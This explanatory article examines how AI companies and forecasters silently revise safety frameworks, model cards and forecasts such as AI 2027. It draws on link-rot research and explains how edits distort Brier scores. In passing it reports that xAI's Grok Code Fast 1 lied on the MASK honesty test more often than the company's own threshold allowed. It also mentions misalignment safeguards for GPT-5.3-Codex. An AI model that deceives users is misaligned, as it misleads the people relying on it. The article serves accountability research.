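# Silent revision of public AI forecasts and safety commitments

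## What a silent revision is and why a fixed record matters

A silent revision is a change to a published document that the publisher does not identify in its own account of the revision. It can happen to any text on a page its publisher controls. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied it in AI by comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies with what the companies told readers about the changes. Forecasters and AI companies publish predictions, policies and technical documentation on websites they can edit at any time. Months later, outsiders return to those texts to check whether a forecaster was right or a company did what it promised, which they can do only if they know the wording at the time.

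### Forecasts, safety frameworks and model cards

A public AI forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects they will have, by some date. Forecasts come from researchers, professional forecasters, company executives and bloggers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from all of these groups, and Todd's own, against 18 months of progress. One of the best-known forecasts is AI 2027, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Newspapers have covered the group's dates repeatedly, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the group testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Readers use a forecast to decide how soon to prepare for something, and the forecaster's record to decide how much to trust the date.

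A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Twelve companies had published one when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commit the company to safeguards once a model reaches them. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. California and New York now require leading developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice puts similar obligations on its signatories. However, Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies still write the substance of the frameworks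 themselves.

A model card is a developer's description of one AI model, its tests and its limits. Longer versions for leading models are called system cards. Anthropic publishes one with each new model family, covering benchmark performance, known limitations and the results of safety evaluations. Watchdogs compare the card with the developer's framework. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher, who writes for the monitoring nonprofit The Midas Project, argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Settling that dispute requires the safety report and the framework as they stood in February 2026.

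### How a page changes in place

When someone opens a web address, the publisher's server sends whatever file is stored there at that moment. If the publisher edits a page, the next visitor sees the new wording at the same address, with nothing to mark where the old wording was. A publisher can also replace a PDF by uploading a new file under the old name. The publisher may keep the earlier version, but visitors can't request it unless the publisher links to it. A "last updated" line helps only a little, because the publisher controls that too.

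Most such edits are minor. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks policy pages, found that OpenAI reworded its safety page between 12 and 24 May 2026, and judged that the company's commitments stayed the same. On 2 June OpenAI cut the page from 14 sentences to 11, which ConductAtlas judged had no material effect on the commitments. But someone who opened the page on 3 June would have needed an earlier copy to read the missing sentences and judge for themselves.

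### What counts as silent

Whether a revision is silent depends on the *revision account*, meaning whatever the publisher says about what changed. This can be an announcement, a table of versions, or a *changelog*, which is a dated list of changes between versions. The fullest kind is a *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every word added or removed. A redline doesn't separate editorial changes from *material* ones, which change what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. When Anthropic moved its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline contained 15 separate edits. Zhu found that six were editorial and that the other nine produced five material changes.

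Under Zhu's test, a revision is silent if someone who read only the account would not learn which commitment had changed and in what direction. A journalist's discovery of the change does not count as disclosure, and neither does an employee's remark in a personal capacity. The term does not imply a motive, so it applies whether an editor forgot to mention the change or hid it.

A single revision can disclose some changes and omit others, so "silent" describes an individual change rather than the whole document. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it openly stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI also published a changelog with twelve items, but none of them covers an earlier commitment to "continue to enable external research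 and government access", which Zhu traced to a much weaker, discretionary clause on third-party evaluation in the new version.

A revision can have any of four properties. It is *dated* if the publisher gives the day of the change, *announced* if the publisher tells readers that there was one, and *itemised* if the publisher lists each change. The fourth property is that the *earlier version is still available* from the publisher. Suppose a company's policy contains this invented sentence: "Before we release a new model, an outside laboratory will test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon." The company then changes "will" to "may", so it can skip the test without breaking its policy. How much a reader can find out about the change depends on which of the four properties the revision has.

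| What the company does | Dated | Announced | Itemised | Earlier version available | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the file and does nothing more | No | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Adds a new "last updated" date | Yes | No | No | No | That something changed |
| Publishes a dated post about having "refined our approach to outside testing" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Where to look, but not what changed |
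| Adds a dated changelog line, "outside testing is now optional", and deletes the old file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | What changed, on the company's word |
| Leaves the old file online beside the new one, without comment | No | No | No | Yes | The whole change, after a word-by-word comparison |

The last case is still a silent revision, because the company's account does not identify the change, though a patient reader can work out what changed. The post about a "refined" approach is harder to classify. Zhu counts such a change as silent under a strict reading, by which 64% of material changes are silent, but not under a lenient one.

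Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) offers a related scheme for online platforms, which sorts policy changes by how early users heard of them, through which channel, and whether they could refuse. A change to LinkedIn's privacy policy on using data to train AI is at the bottom of its scale. The change had no clear effective date and was not announced even in the policy itself. The scheme covers dates and announcements well, but it doesn't cover whether the notice listed every change or whether the old text survived, which matter more to someone checking a promise.

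### The forms an edit takes

The simplest form of silent revision is overwriting, where new text replaces old text on the same page. OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy this way, according to AI Now Institute's *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare*. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, objected that the remaining language was vague and raised questions about how OpenAI would enforce it.

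A *same-label re-upload* replaces a file with a changed one under the same address or version number. This is worse than ordinary overwriting for anyone who cites documents carefully, because two readers can both quote "version 1.1" and have different texts. Zhu found nine such files among the frameworks. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname, but Meta's were substantive. In a second copy of its version 1.1, which Zhu dates to 28 March 2025, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equal the most capable existing ones. It also changed the trigger for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

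A publisher can also remove a page altogether, so that its address returns an error or leads somewhere else. The reader then knows that something is missing but cannot tell removal from link rot, the ordinary decay of web addresses.

Moving a commitment to another document is harder to notice. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included expectations of independent validation of its security work, sampling-based audits and tests by expert outside attackers. Version 3.0 omits these passages. The nearest counterpart is a more general statement about regular testing and independent review in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that connects the two. Readers who compare only the two versions of the policy will conclude that Anthropic dropped the commitment. Reading the other document alone won't show them that the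 commitment was once more detailed.

Sometimes the publisher announces a change but describes it only in general terms. Google DeepMind told readers in September 2025 that it had "sharpened" the capability levels in its framework. One of those levels had concerned AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new text refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting" how often the company updates its framework. Microsoft had changed the interval between reviews from every six months to at least every twelve months.

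Finally, a publisher can describe its changes but withdraw the old versions. The changelog in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the first three were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu looked for them, so readers cannot check the itemised changes. Anthropic has not done this everywhere. An August 2025 copy of its Transparency Hub, a page on how it meets its voluntary commitments, is still available as a PDF (Anthropic, 2025), and anyone can compare it with the live page.

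### What accountability needs

Holding someone to their words requires a known text, date, and author, and a later comparison with what happened. For example, in August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. That reply is debatable, but the debate is about a specific sentence that was in force on a specific day. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, and Zhu found no account of the revision from the company. Someone who reads only the latest framework will not find the limit that the model exceeded.

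Even forecasters who want to be checked can have trouble establishing what was predicted and when. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland reconstructed their past estimates of when artificial general intelligence would arrive. For some entries, they knew which year they had named but not which part of it, so they assumed the middle of the year. They found no numbers for Kokotajlo's views between 2013 and 2017. When grading an article from March 2025, Todd linked to an archived copy, which is good practice. But that copy dates from February 2026, so on its own it shows only how the article read eleven months after publication.

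Readers can attribute a forecast to the wrong person when the page doesn't make its owner obvious. The AI Futures Project's website for its forecasting model originally opened with Lifland's settings. Several newspapers took the result for Kokotajlo's view, although an explanation on the page gave the correct attribution. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The group then changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings and announced the change in a post. Without that post, a reader who checked the newspaper stories against the site would have found a different person's forecast and no explanation.

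Comparing a forecast with the outcome is fairly routine when the forecast's text is fixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the pace in the authors' scenario. They later raised this to about 75% in a note marked July 2026, and left the original figure above it. The State of AI Report, which each year makes predictions for the following year, has a stricter rule against ever editing the original wording or quietly revising a verdict. Its 2026 edition graded ten forecasts as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and gave a reason for each.

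Even a complete, unchanged record can leave a forecast's meaning unclear. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the question of what probability Anthropic attached to its prediction, since only some of the company's statements suggest it meant more than 50%.

### Changing one's mind

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for updating them. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's old and new median dates, late 2029 and mid-2028, side by side for AI good enough to replace a company's human software engineers. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, and their *Q3.5 Timelines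 Update* set this beside Kokotajlo's previous estimate of even odds before 2029. Because both updates include the earlier estimates, readers who think the group changes its mind too often can count the changes.

Companies can also have good reasons to rewrite a policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Gallagher openly criticised the decision, but both sides know what the company gave up.

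When a publisher doesn't explain a revision, outsiders have much less evidence of why it was made. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI's framework used "would" for its commitments in February 2025 and "may" throughout by August. They acknowledge that a company might make such an edit because it has learned that a commitment was badly calibrated, or might change its public wording without changing its practice. It might also be promising less. xAI published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell which of the three applies.

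## How web pages disappear or change after they are cited

Most web pages that change or disappear do so for ordinary reasons, such as a site redesign or a lapsed domain. Knowing how often this happens helps put silent revisions of forecasts and safety policies in context. Researchers have been measuring these changes for more than twenty years. They distinguish *link rot*, where the address fails, from *content drift*, where the address still works but the page has changed.

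The most recent figures come from *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026). In October 2026, Zhang tried to fetch 4,795 web pages that question-answering systems had cited as sources in 2023. The usual test found that 11.8% of the addresses were dead, and a stricter test found that 16.0% no longer served the cited content. Of the pages that were still readable and had supported the system's claim in 2023, 5.8% no longer supported it.

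Older web pages are more likely to have disappeared. According to Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), 38% of pages that existed in 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 8% of pages that existed in 2023. Institutions meant to preserve documents also lose them. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, found that more than a fifth of Europe's online research repositories were dead, and that about 12,000 scholarly works referred to or used material in them.

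### Testing whether a page still exists

In *Scholarly Context Not Found*, Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) tested web links with a procedure similar to those of most later studies. They extracted more than a million web references from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. A program requested each address and followed any redirects to a final response. Every response carries a three-digit status code, such as 404 if the server found no such page or 200 if it returned a page normally. The researchers counted a link as alive if its final code was in the 200s, and they retried failures two weeks later in case a server had been down temporarily.

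They also searched six web archives for a copy of each page from around the article's publication date. In a summary for LSE (2015), they explained that they accepted copies made within 14 days, which they called a somewhat arbitrary window, and that about 75% of the references had no such copy. They counted an article as having "reference rot" if even one of its web references was dead or lacked a copy. One in five articles had reference rot, as did seven in ten of those that cited the web. Both figures are shares of articles, but Macgregor and Davidson mistakenly give the first as a fifth of links.

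Pew Research Center sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, which stores periodic snapshots of the web. It counted a page as gone only if the page returned one of nine error codes that definitely indicate a missing page or server. By that test, 25% of pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared, 16% from sites that otherwise still worked and 9% because the whole site was gone.

However, a code of 200 shows only that the server returned something, which could be a notice that the page is missing, the site's home page, or a check that the visitor is human. For *Perma*, Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014) collected all 555 web links in US Supreme Court opinions since 1996, and 353 of them returned a 200. Assistants compared each of those pages with the footnote that cited it and found the cited material on 277. Of the other 76, 32 had redirected to a different page and 29 were error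 pages that wrongly returned a 200. Overall, about half of the 555 links no longer led to the cited material.

Millions of links are too many to check by hand, so Zhang looked for simple automatic signs that a page reported as "found" was not really there. One method is to request an address made of 16 random characters from the same site, which almost certainly doesn't exist. About 13% of the sites that responded still returned a 200, the status code for a successful request, and a program can compare that response with the one for the link being checked. The best simple rule flagged a response if it resembled the site's response to the random address, if the site had redirected the request to its home page, or if the text was shorter than 930 characters. In a reviewed sample, the rule flagged 86% of the unusable responses and about 6% of the good ones.

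Without a check of this kind, Zhang would have treated every HTTP 200 response as the real page and found a drift rate of 21.9% instead of 5.8%. In 217 of the 274 apparent changes, the program had not received the page's content. Anyone who monitors AI companies' policies with a script faces the same problem, since a bot check at the usual address can look like a deleted commitment.

### Measuring how much a page has changed

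To detect drift, researchers need a copy of the page as it was when someone cited it. For *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues took the references from the 2014 study and searched 19 archives for two copies of each page, the last from before the citing article's publication and the first from after it. They kept a reference only if the two copies matched, because a page that read the same before and after publication probably read that way when the author cited it. About 30% of the references passed. In August 2015 they fetched the live versions of those pages and had text to compare for 241,091 references.

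They scored each pair of texts from 0 to 100 on four measures of similarity. One is the Jaccard coefficient, which in their version takes the distinct characters in each text and divides the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Their example compares "birds eat cats" with "birds eat cake". The first phrase has ten distinct characters (b, i, r, d, s, e, a, t, c and the space), and the second has the same ten plus k. The score is therefore

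$$100 \times \frac{10}{11} = 90.9$$

The Sørensen-Dice coefficient gives double weight to what the texts share and scores this pair 95.2. Cosine similarity compares the distinctive words, so the loss of "cats" lowers the score to 50.3. Simhash reduces each text to a short fingerprint that is sensitive to word order and small edits, and gives 73.4. The average of the four scores is 77.5.

Jones and colleagues counted a page as drifted if it fell short of a perfect similarity score, and 76% did. This standard is very strict, because a small change to a page's footer can be enough to fail it. Only about 25% of the references from 2012 articles still led to an unchanged page in 2015, but about 60% to 70% led to a similar one if the cut-off is lowered to 80. However, the method leaves out pages that changed around the time of publication, which have probably drifted more than the rest.

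Human readers can check whether a page still contains what the author cited, which is more useful than checking only whether the link works. *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain, 2021) examined links in New York Times articles published from 1996 to mid-2019. The articles contained about 2.3 million links to other sites, and a quarter of those that pointed to a specific page were dead. Reviewers then read a random sample of the working links and found that 4% of those from 2019 had drifted, meaning that the page no longer showed what the article cited, compared with 25% of those from 2009. One 2008 article linked to a New York City councillor's official page, and the address now leads to the page of the seat's current holder.

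| Study | Working links compared | What counted as drift | Share that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 241,091 in scientific articles | Any measurable difference in the text | 76% |
| Zittrain and colleagues | 353 in Supreme Court opinions | A reader did not find the cited material | 22% |
| Bowers and colleagues | 4,500 in New York Times articles | A reader did not find the relevant information | 13% |
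| Zhang | 981 claims with sources from 2023 | A language model judged that the page no longer supported the claim | 5.8% |

The links differ in age and type, but much of the spread in the figures comes from differing definitions. The 76% figure is the largest and the least relevant to accountability, because someone checking a promise wants to know whether a particular sentence is still there. Even the 22% for the Supreme Court consists mostly of redirects and disguised error pages. The assistants recorded that someone had updated the page in only five of the 353 cases. Zhang's figure is weakened by incomplete coverage. The study began with 6,156 pairs of claims and sources, but a quarter of the cited pages blocked the program, and others were dead or unreadable.

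None of these studies is about companies' own policies. The nearest equivalent is *Privacy Policies over Time* (2021), in which Amos, Acar and colleagues collected just over a million English-language privacy policies from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The policies came from more than 130,000 websites and spanned two decades. During that time, they doubled in length and became harder to read. The dataset shows that outsiders can reconstruct the history of company policies on a large scale if an archive happened to copy them. But the researchers studied trends in the policies' content and did not test whether each company had told its users about its edits.

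### Why a changed page does more harm than a dead one

Jones and colleagues point out that the error message from a dead link shows readers that something is missing, whereas a changed page looks like any other working page, so readers cannot tell that it has changed. A reader who gets an error may look for an archived copy, but has no reason to when the page loads normally.

Zittrain and colleagues give an example from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The opinion cites the website of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which then funded public radio and television in the US, for a fact about the number of stations. The corporation updated that information without dating the updates, and the website no longer agreed with the opinion. A reader could not tell from the page alone whether the Court had made a mistake or the corporation had changed the number.

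When the page contains a company's commitments, this confusion tends to favour the company. In the invented policy from the previous section, an outside laboratory "will" test each new model before release. Suppose a journalist reports this promise in March and links to the policy, and the company changes "will" to "may" in May. A reader who follows the link in June will probably conclude that the journalist exaggerated. If the company had deleted the page instead, the reader would at least have noticed that it was missing.

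A reader needs a copy from before the edit to see what changed, and often there isn't one. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's dataset against the Wayback Machine. About a tenth of the pages were dead and had no copy there. Another 18% were still online but had no copy either, so if their publishers rewrote them, a reader could find the old text only if a smaller archive had saved it. The copy also has to date from close to when the page was cited. For 70% of the references they started with, Jones and colleagues could not establish what the page had contained at that time.

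### What the drift figures leave out

None of these percentages measures the rate of silent revision, because most drift is innocent. For *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, McCown, Chan and colleagues downloaded 4,387 linked pages three times a week for 25 weeks in 2004 and 2005. About a third changed size at least once. The researchers inspected a sample of the pages with larger changes and found that the main cause was rotating advertisements. Many references also point to pages that nobody expects to stay the same. Almost a third of the references in the Jones dataset were to a site's home page, most often that of R, a statistical programming language.

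The studies also did not compare the changes they found with what publishers had told readers. The amount of drift does not show whether a revision was silent, because a publisher can record large changes in a changelog and make small ones without notice. It is hard to guess whether safety frameworks drift more or less than ordinary pages. Many are formal documents with version numbers, which should make them more stable, but companies are revising them quickly as their models improve.

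The larger problem is that similarity scores do not measure how important a change is. One example is changing "will" to "may" in the invented sentence "Before we release a new model, an outside laboratory will test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon." Every letter in both words also appears elsewhere in the sentence, so the two versions have exactly the same set of characters. Their Jaccard score, calculated as Jones and colleagues did it, is 100, and so is their Sørensen-Dice score.

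Comparing whole words helps a little. Each version of the sentence has 19 distinct words, and 18 of the 20 distinct words across the two versions appear in both, for a score of 90. But a full policy almost certainly uses both "will" and "may" elsewhere, in which case the two sets of words are identical and the score goes back to 100.

Simhash and cosine similarity can register an edit like this, since they don't just compare sets of characters, but one word changes their scores very little in a long document. They can also rank changes in the wrong order. Jones and colleagues' other example turns "birds eat cats" into "cats eat birds", which reverses the meaning but gets an average score of 91.8, compared with 77.5 for swapping "cats" for "cake". A new menu on every page of a company's website would lower the scores much more than the loss of a safety commitment, so anyone who sorted the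 company's edits by similarity and read only the biggest would find the redesigns and miss the "may".

A rule that flags every difference would catch the edit, but a person would also have to read through every corrected typo. Zhang's approach is more promising because it starts from a specific claim. If the claim is that an outside laboratory will test each new model, a careful judge should find that a page with "may" no longer supports it. Zhang's judge was a language model that was given only the best-matching 4,000 characters of each page, and it might overlook one word. The method also works only if someone recorded the promise and the supporting passage before the company changed them.

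## How editing a forecast defeats later scoring

A forecast should be easier to check than a safety policy, because the part that matters is usually one probability and one date. That also makes it easier to tamper with, since a forecaster can make a bad prediction look good by changing a single digit after publication. A similarity score for the two versions of the page would still be close to 100.

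### What a scorable forecast needs

To score a forecast, a reader needs an exact question, a probability (or a probability distribution over dates), the date the forecast was made, and a rule for deciding what happened. "AI will soon transform programming" has none of these. This invented forecast has all four: "As of 1 January, there is a 70% chance that this company will publish its model's weights by 31 December. I will check the company's website to decide whether it did."

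The question and the rule for judging it are usually the hard parts of making a forecast scorable. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This definition is exact, but only the company could measure whether it had been met. An earlier step in the same forecast, the saturation of RE-Bench, is much easier to judge. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks with objective scores, and the forecasters counted it as saturated once a model averaged 1.5 without costing more per task than a human.

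Without a fixed rule for combining results, graders have to choose one after seeing the data. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found that progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They led with the less flattering figure and explained why. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method, and disclosed that they had dropped some older predictions.

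### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

The logarithmic score depends only on $r$, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

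$$L = -\ln r$$

The logarithmic score, for which lower is also better, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% has a Brier score of 0.81, and a forecast of 99% has a slightly worse score of 0.98. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6.

Many AI forecasts are distributions over dates. A scorer can turn one into a separate yes-or-no question for every date $t$: has it happened yet? If $F(t)$ is the forecast probability that the event has happened by $t$, and $T$ is when it really happens, adding up the Brier scores over time gives

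$$\int \left(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[t \ge T]\right)^2 dt$$

This is the continuous ranked probability score. The scorer needs the forecaster's whole curve to calculate it, but a published median gives only one point on that curve.

All of these rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that the probability is $q$ but publishes $p$. The expected Brier score is

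$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The choice of $p$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$. If the forecaster's true belief is 70%, publishing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25.

This argument assumes that the forecaster doesn't know the outcome when choosing $p$. Someone who can edit the page after the event does know it, so $q$ is 0 or 1, and setting $p$ equal to $q$ earns a perfect score. Editing before the deadline, when most of the evidence is in, is a milder form of the same problem. Being able to edit also weakens the incentive to be honest at the start. If readers will score only the last number on the page, the first number doesn't affect the score, so the forecaster is free to choose whichever one attracts the most attention.

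### What an edit does to the score

Suppose the company in the invented forecast does not publish its weights. The 70% forecast from January scores 0.49. But at the start of September the forecaster changed "70%" to "30%" without a note, so a reader who opens the page after the deadline calculates 0.09, which is a good score. Neither figure describes the year properly, because the forecaster held one view for eight months and the other for four. Weighting by time gives

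$$\frac{8 \times 0.49 + 4 \times 0.09}{12} \approx 0.36$$

The forecaster gets credit for the change of mind, but only from September.

Deleting forecasts can distort a score even more than editing them. Suppose a forecaster publishes ten predictions at 80% and six come true. Each success scores 0.04 and each miss 0.64, for an average of 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. If the forecaster then deletes three of the four misses, the remaining seven predictions average 0.13, which is better than the 0.16 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from predictions at 80%. A related practice in medical research is outcome switching, in which researchers report a different outcome from the one their trial set out to measure.

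| What the reader scores | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for an event that fails | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| The same forecast after an edit to 30% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight months at 70% and four at 30% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ten forecasts at 80%, six correct | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| The same ten after the deletion of three misses | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.69 |

### Edits that leave the probability alone

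Changing a forecast's deadline can alter its score just as much as changing its probability. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that an event will happen by the end of 2027, and it happens in March 2028. The forecast scores 0.64. If the forecaster has meanwhile changed "2027" to "2028", it scores 0.04.

Deadlines given as a number of years from now are especially vulnerable to editing, because changing the date on the page also changes the deadline. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *Timelines Forecast*, said Jurkovic's median moved from three years to four during 2025. Readers can convert those figures into calendar years only if they know when Jurkovic gave each one.

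Changes to a definition are harder to spot. The AI Futures Project first forecast the "superhuman coder" and now forecasts the "automated coder". It defines the new milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland considers this somewhat easier to reach than the old milestone. An earlier date in the new forecast could therefore reflect a changed opinion or just the easier milestone.

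Changing the conditions attached to a forecast can also make it impossible to score. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention. Their supporting documents implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The group decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and edited the documents to match. If a forecast gave a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 and a government pause prevented it, the forecast would score 0.36 if it had allowed for pauses, but nobody could score it if it had assumed there would be none.

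Changing a displayed default can have a similar effect. When the group's website switched from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's, visitors saw a different date although neither forecaster had changed their mind.

### AI 2027 in April 2025

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been through most of these kinds of edit, and the group has left enough of a record for outsiders to follow them. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a future in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. *Timelines Forecast* used two models to estimate when the coder would arrive. One extended METR's trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench and added the time needed to get from there to real engineering work. The forecasters then adjusted for factors outside the models.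 Their median dates were:

| Forecaster | Task-length model | RE-Bench model | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | None given | 2032 | 2033 |

All three overall medians were later than the scenario's date, and the uncertainty was large. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

*AI 2027* acknowledged the gap in its first footnote, which Kokotajlo later quoted in the comments on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The footnote said that the median date for artificial general intelligence was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts", and that the scenario showed something like the mode. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the median comes later than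 the mode. For example, Lifland's version of the RE-Bench model had a modal year of 2027 and a median of December 2028.

Kokotajlo added that 2027 had been the median when the group chose the date, but had moved to 2028 before publication. The group considered moving the scenario back a year but decided that this would take too long and would not change the implications. Lifland gave a similar account on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The explanation is plausible, and the footnote was there from the start. But the footnote did not give Kokotajlo's own median, as he acknowledged in the same comment, and the year in the title was much easier to remember.

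If no superhuman coder appears by the end of 2027, how harshly readers should judge the forecast will depend on which probability they score. The title, taken as a firm prediction, would get a Brier score of 1. Lifland put the probability from the group's revised models at roughly 25% to 40%, which would score between 0.06 and 0.16.

### The unannounced update

Those revised models appeared on the site in June 2025, on the 8th according to the physicist and blogger titotal, who was writing a long critique of the originals at the time. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder had moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the task-length model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the RE-Bench model.

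The critique linked to an archived copy of the original methodology, so readers can still check titotal's criticisms against the text they were about. Most of the criticisms concerned that version, although titotal thought the majority also applied to the new one. In a reply, Lifland apologised for "quietly updating the timelines forecast" and said the group hoped to announce the update soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms and awarded titotal $500, but said they would probably not get to one part of the critique, partly because it was mostly about the original version. Editing a forecast can therefore leave criticism unanswered even when the forecaster is acting in good faith.

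The notice at the top of the page is labeled "2025 May 7 update", a month before the day titotal said the site had changed. Both dates may be right, since Lifland could have finished the new model in May and put it online in June. An archived copy from between the two dates would show whether readers could see it before June. A month makes little difference to a median of 2030, but it would matter a lot for a forecast about the next quarter, because anyone scoring by the label would credit the forecaster with a month of foresight that no reader could have verified.

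Apart from the missing announcement, Lifland documented the update very well. The page shows the April and May medians side by side, and an appendix lists seven changes to the models with the effect of each. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research had the largest effect, adding 13 months to one median and 8 to the other. The revision was unannounced but not silent, because the notice and the appendix identify what changed.

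A much smaller edit to Lifland and Jurkovic's page went undisclosed for roughly six months. Four days after publication, the 90th percentile of Lifland's overall forecast changed from 2050 to ">2050". A copy of the page from October 2025 shows only the new figure. By August 2026, Lifland and Jurkovic had added a note with the old figure and the timing of the change. The edit would noticeably affect the score only if superhuman coders took until about 2050 to arrive.

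Other copies preserve the April forecasts. A version on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, is titled *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* and does not include the May update. FutureSearch reproduced the table in its article *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. But both copies already have ">2050" in place of the figure from the first four days.

In December 2025 the authors went back over the page and labelled their additions with the month. They added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which Lifland had considered doing after titotal's critique. They also disclosed a bug. The model assumed that AI would gradually speed up AI research, and the authors gave an example in which the speed-up rises from 1.1 times to 8.5 times. Halfway there, they had intended it to be

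$$1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{0.5} \approx 1.87$$

but the code calculated

$$1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{0.5} \approx 3.06$$

The error made forecast progress too fast and shifted the median by about nine months. The published medians stayed unchanged, and the correction appeared in the text. That is the right way to handle an error in an old forecast, because readers had already used the faulty number and a scorer should score that number.

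Even a dated note can change after its date. The introduction to AI 2027 now includes a paragraph marked as added on 22 November 2025, which explains that 2027 was the authors' modal year. It ends with a link to their latest forecasts, which are from 26 January 2026, so someone must have updated the link without changing the date. This helps readers who want the current forecast, but the date shows when the authors first added the note, not when they last edited it.

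### Reconstructing what the forecasters had believed

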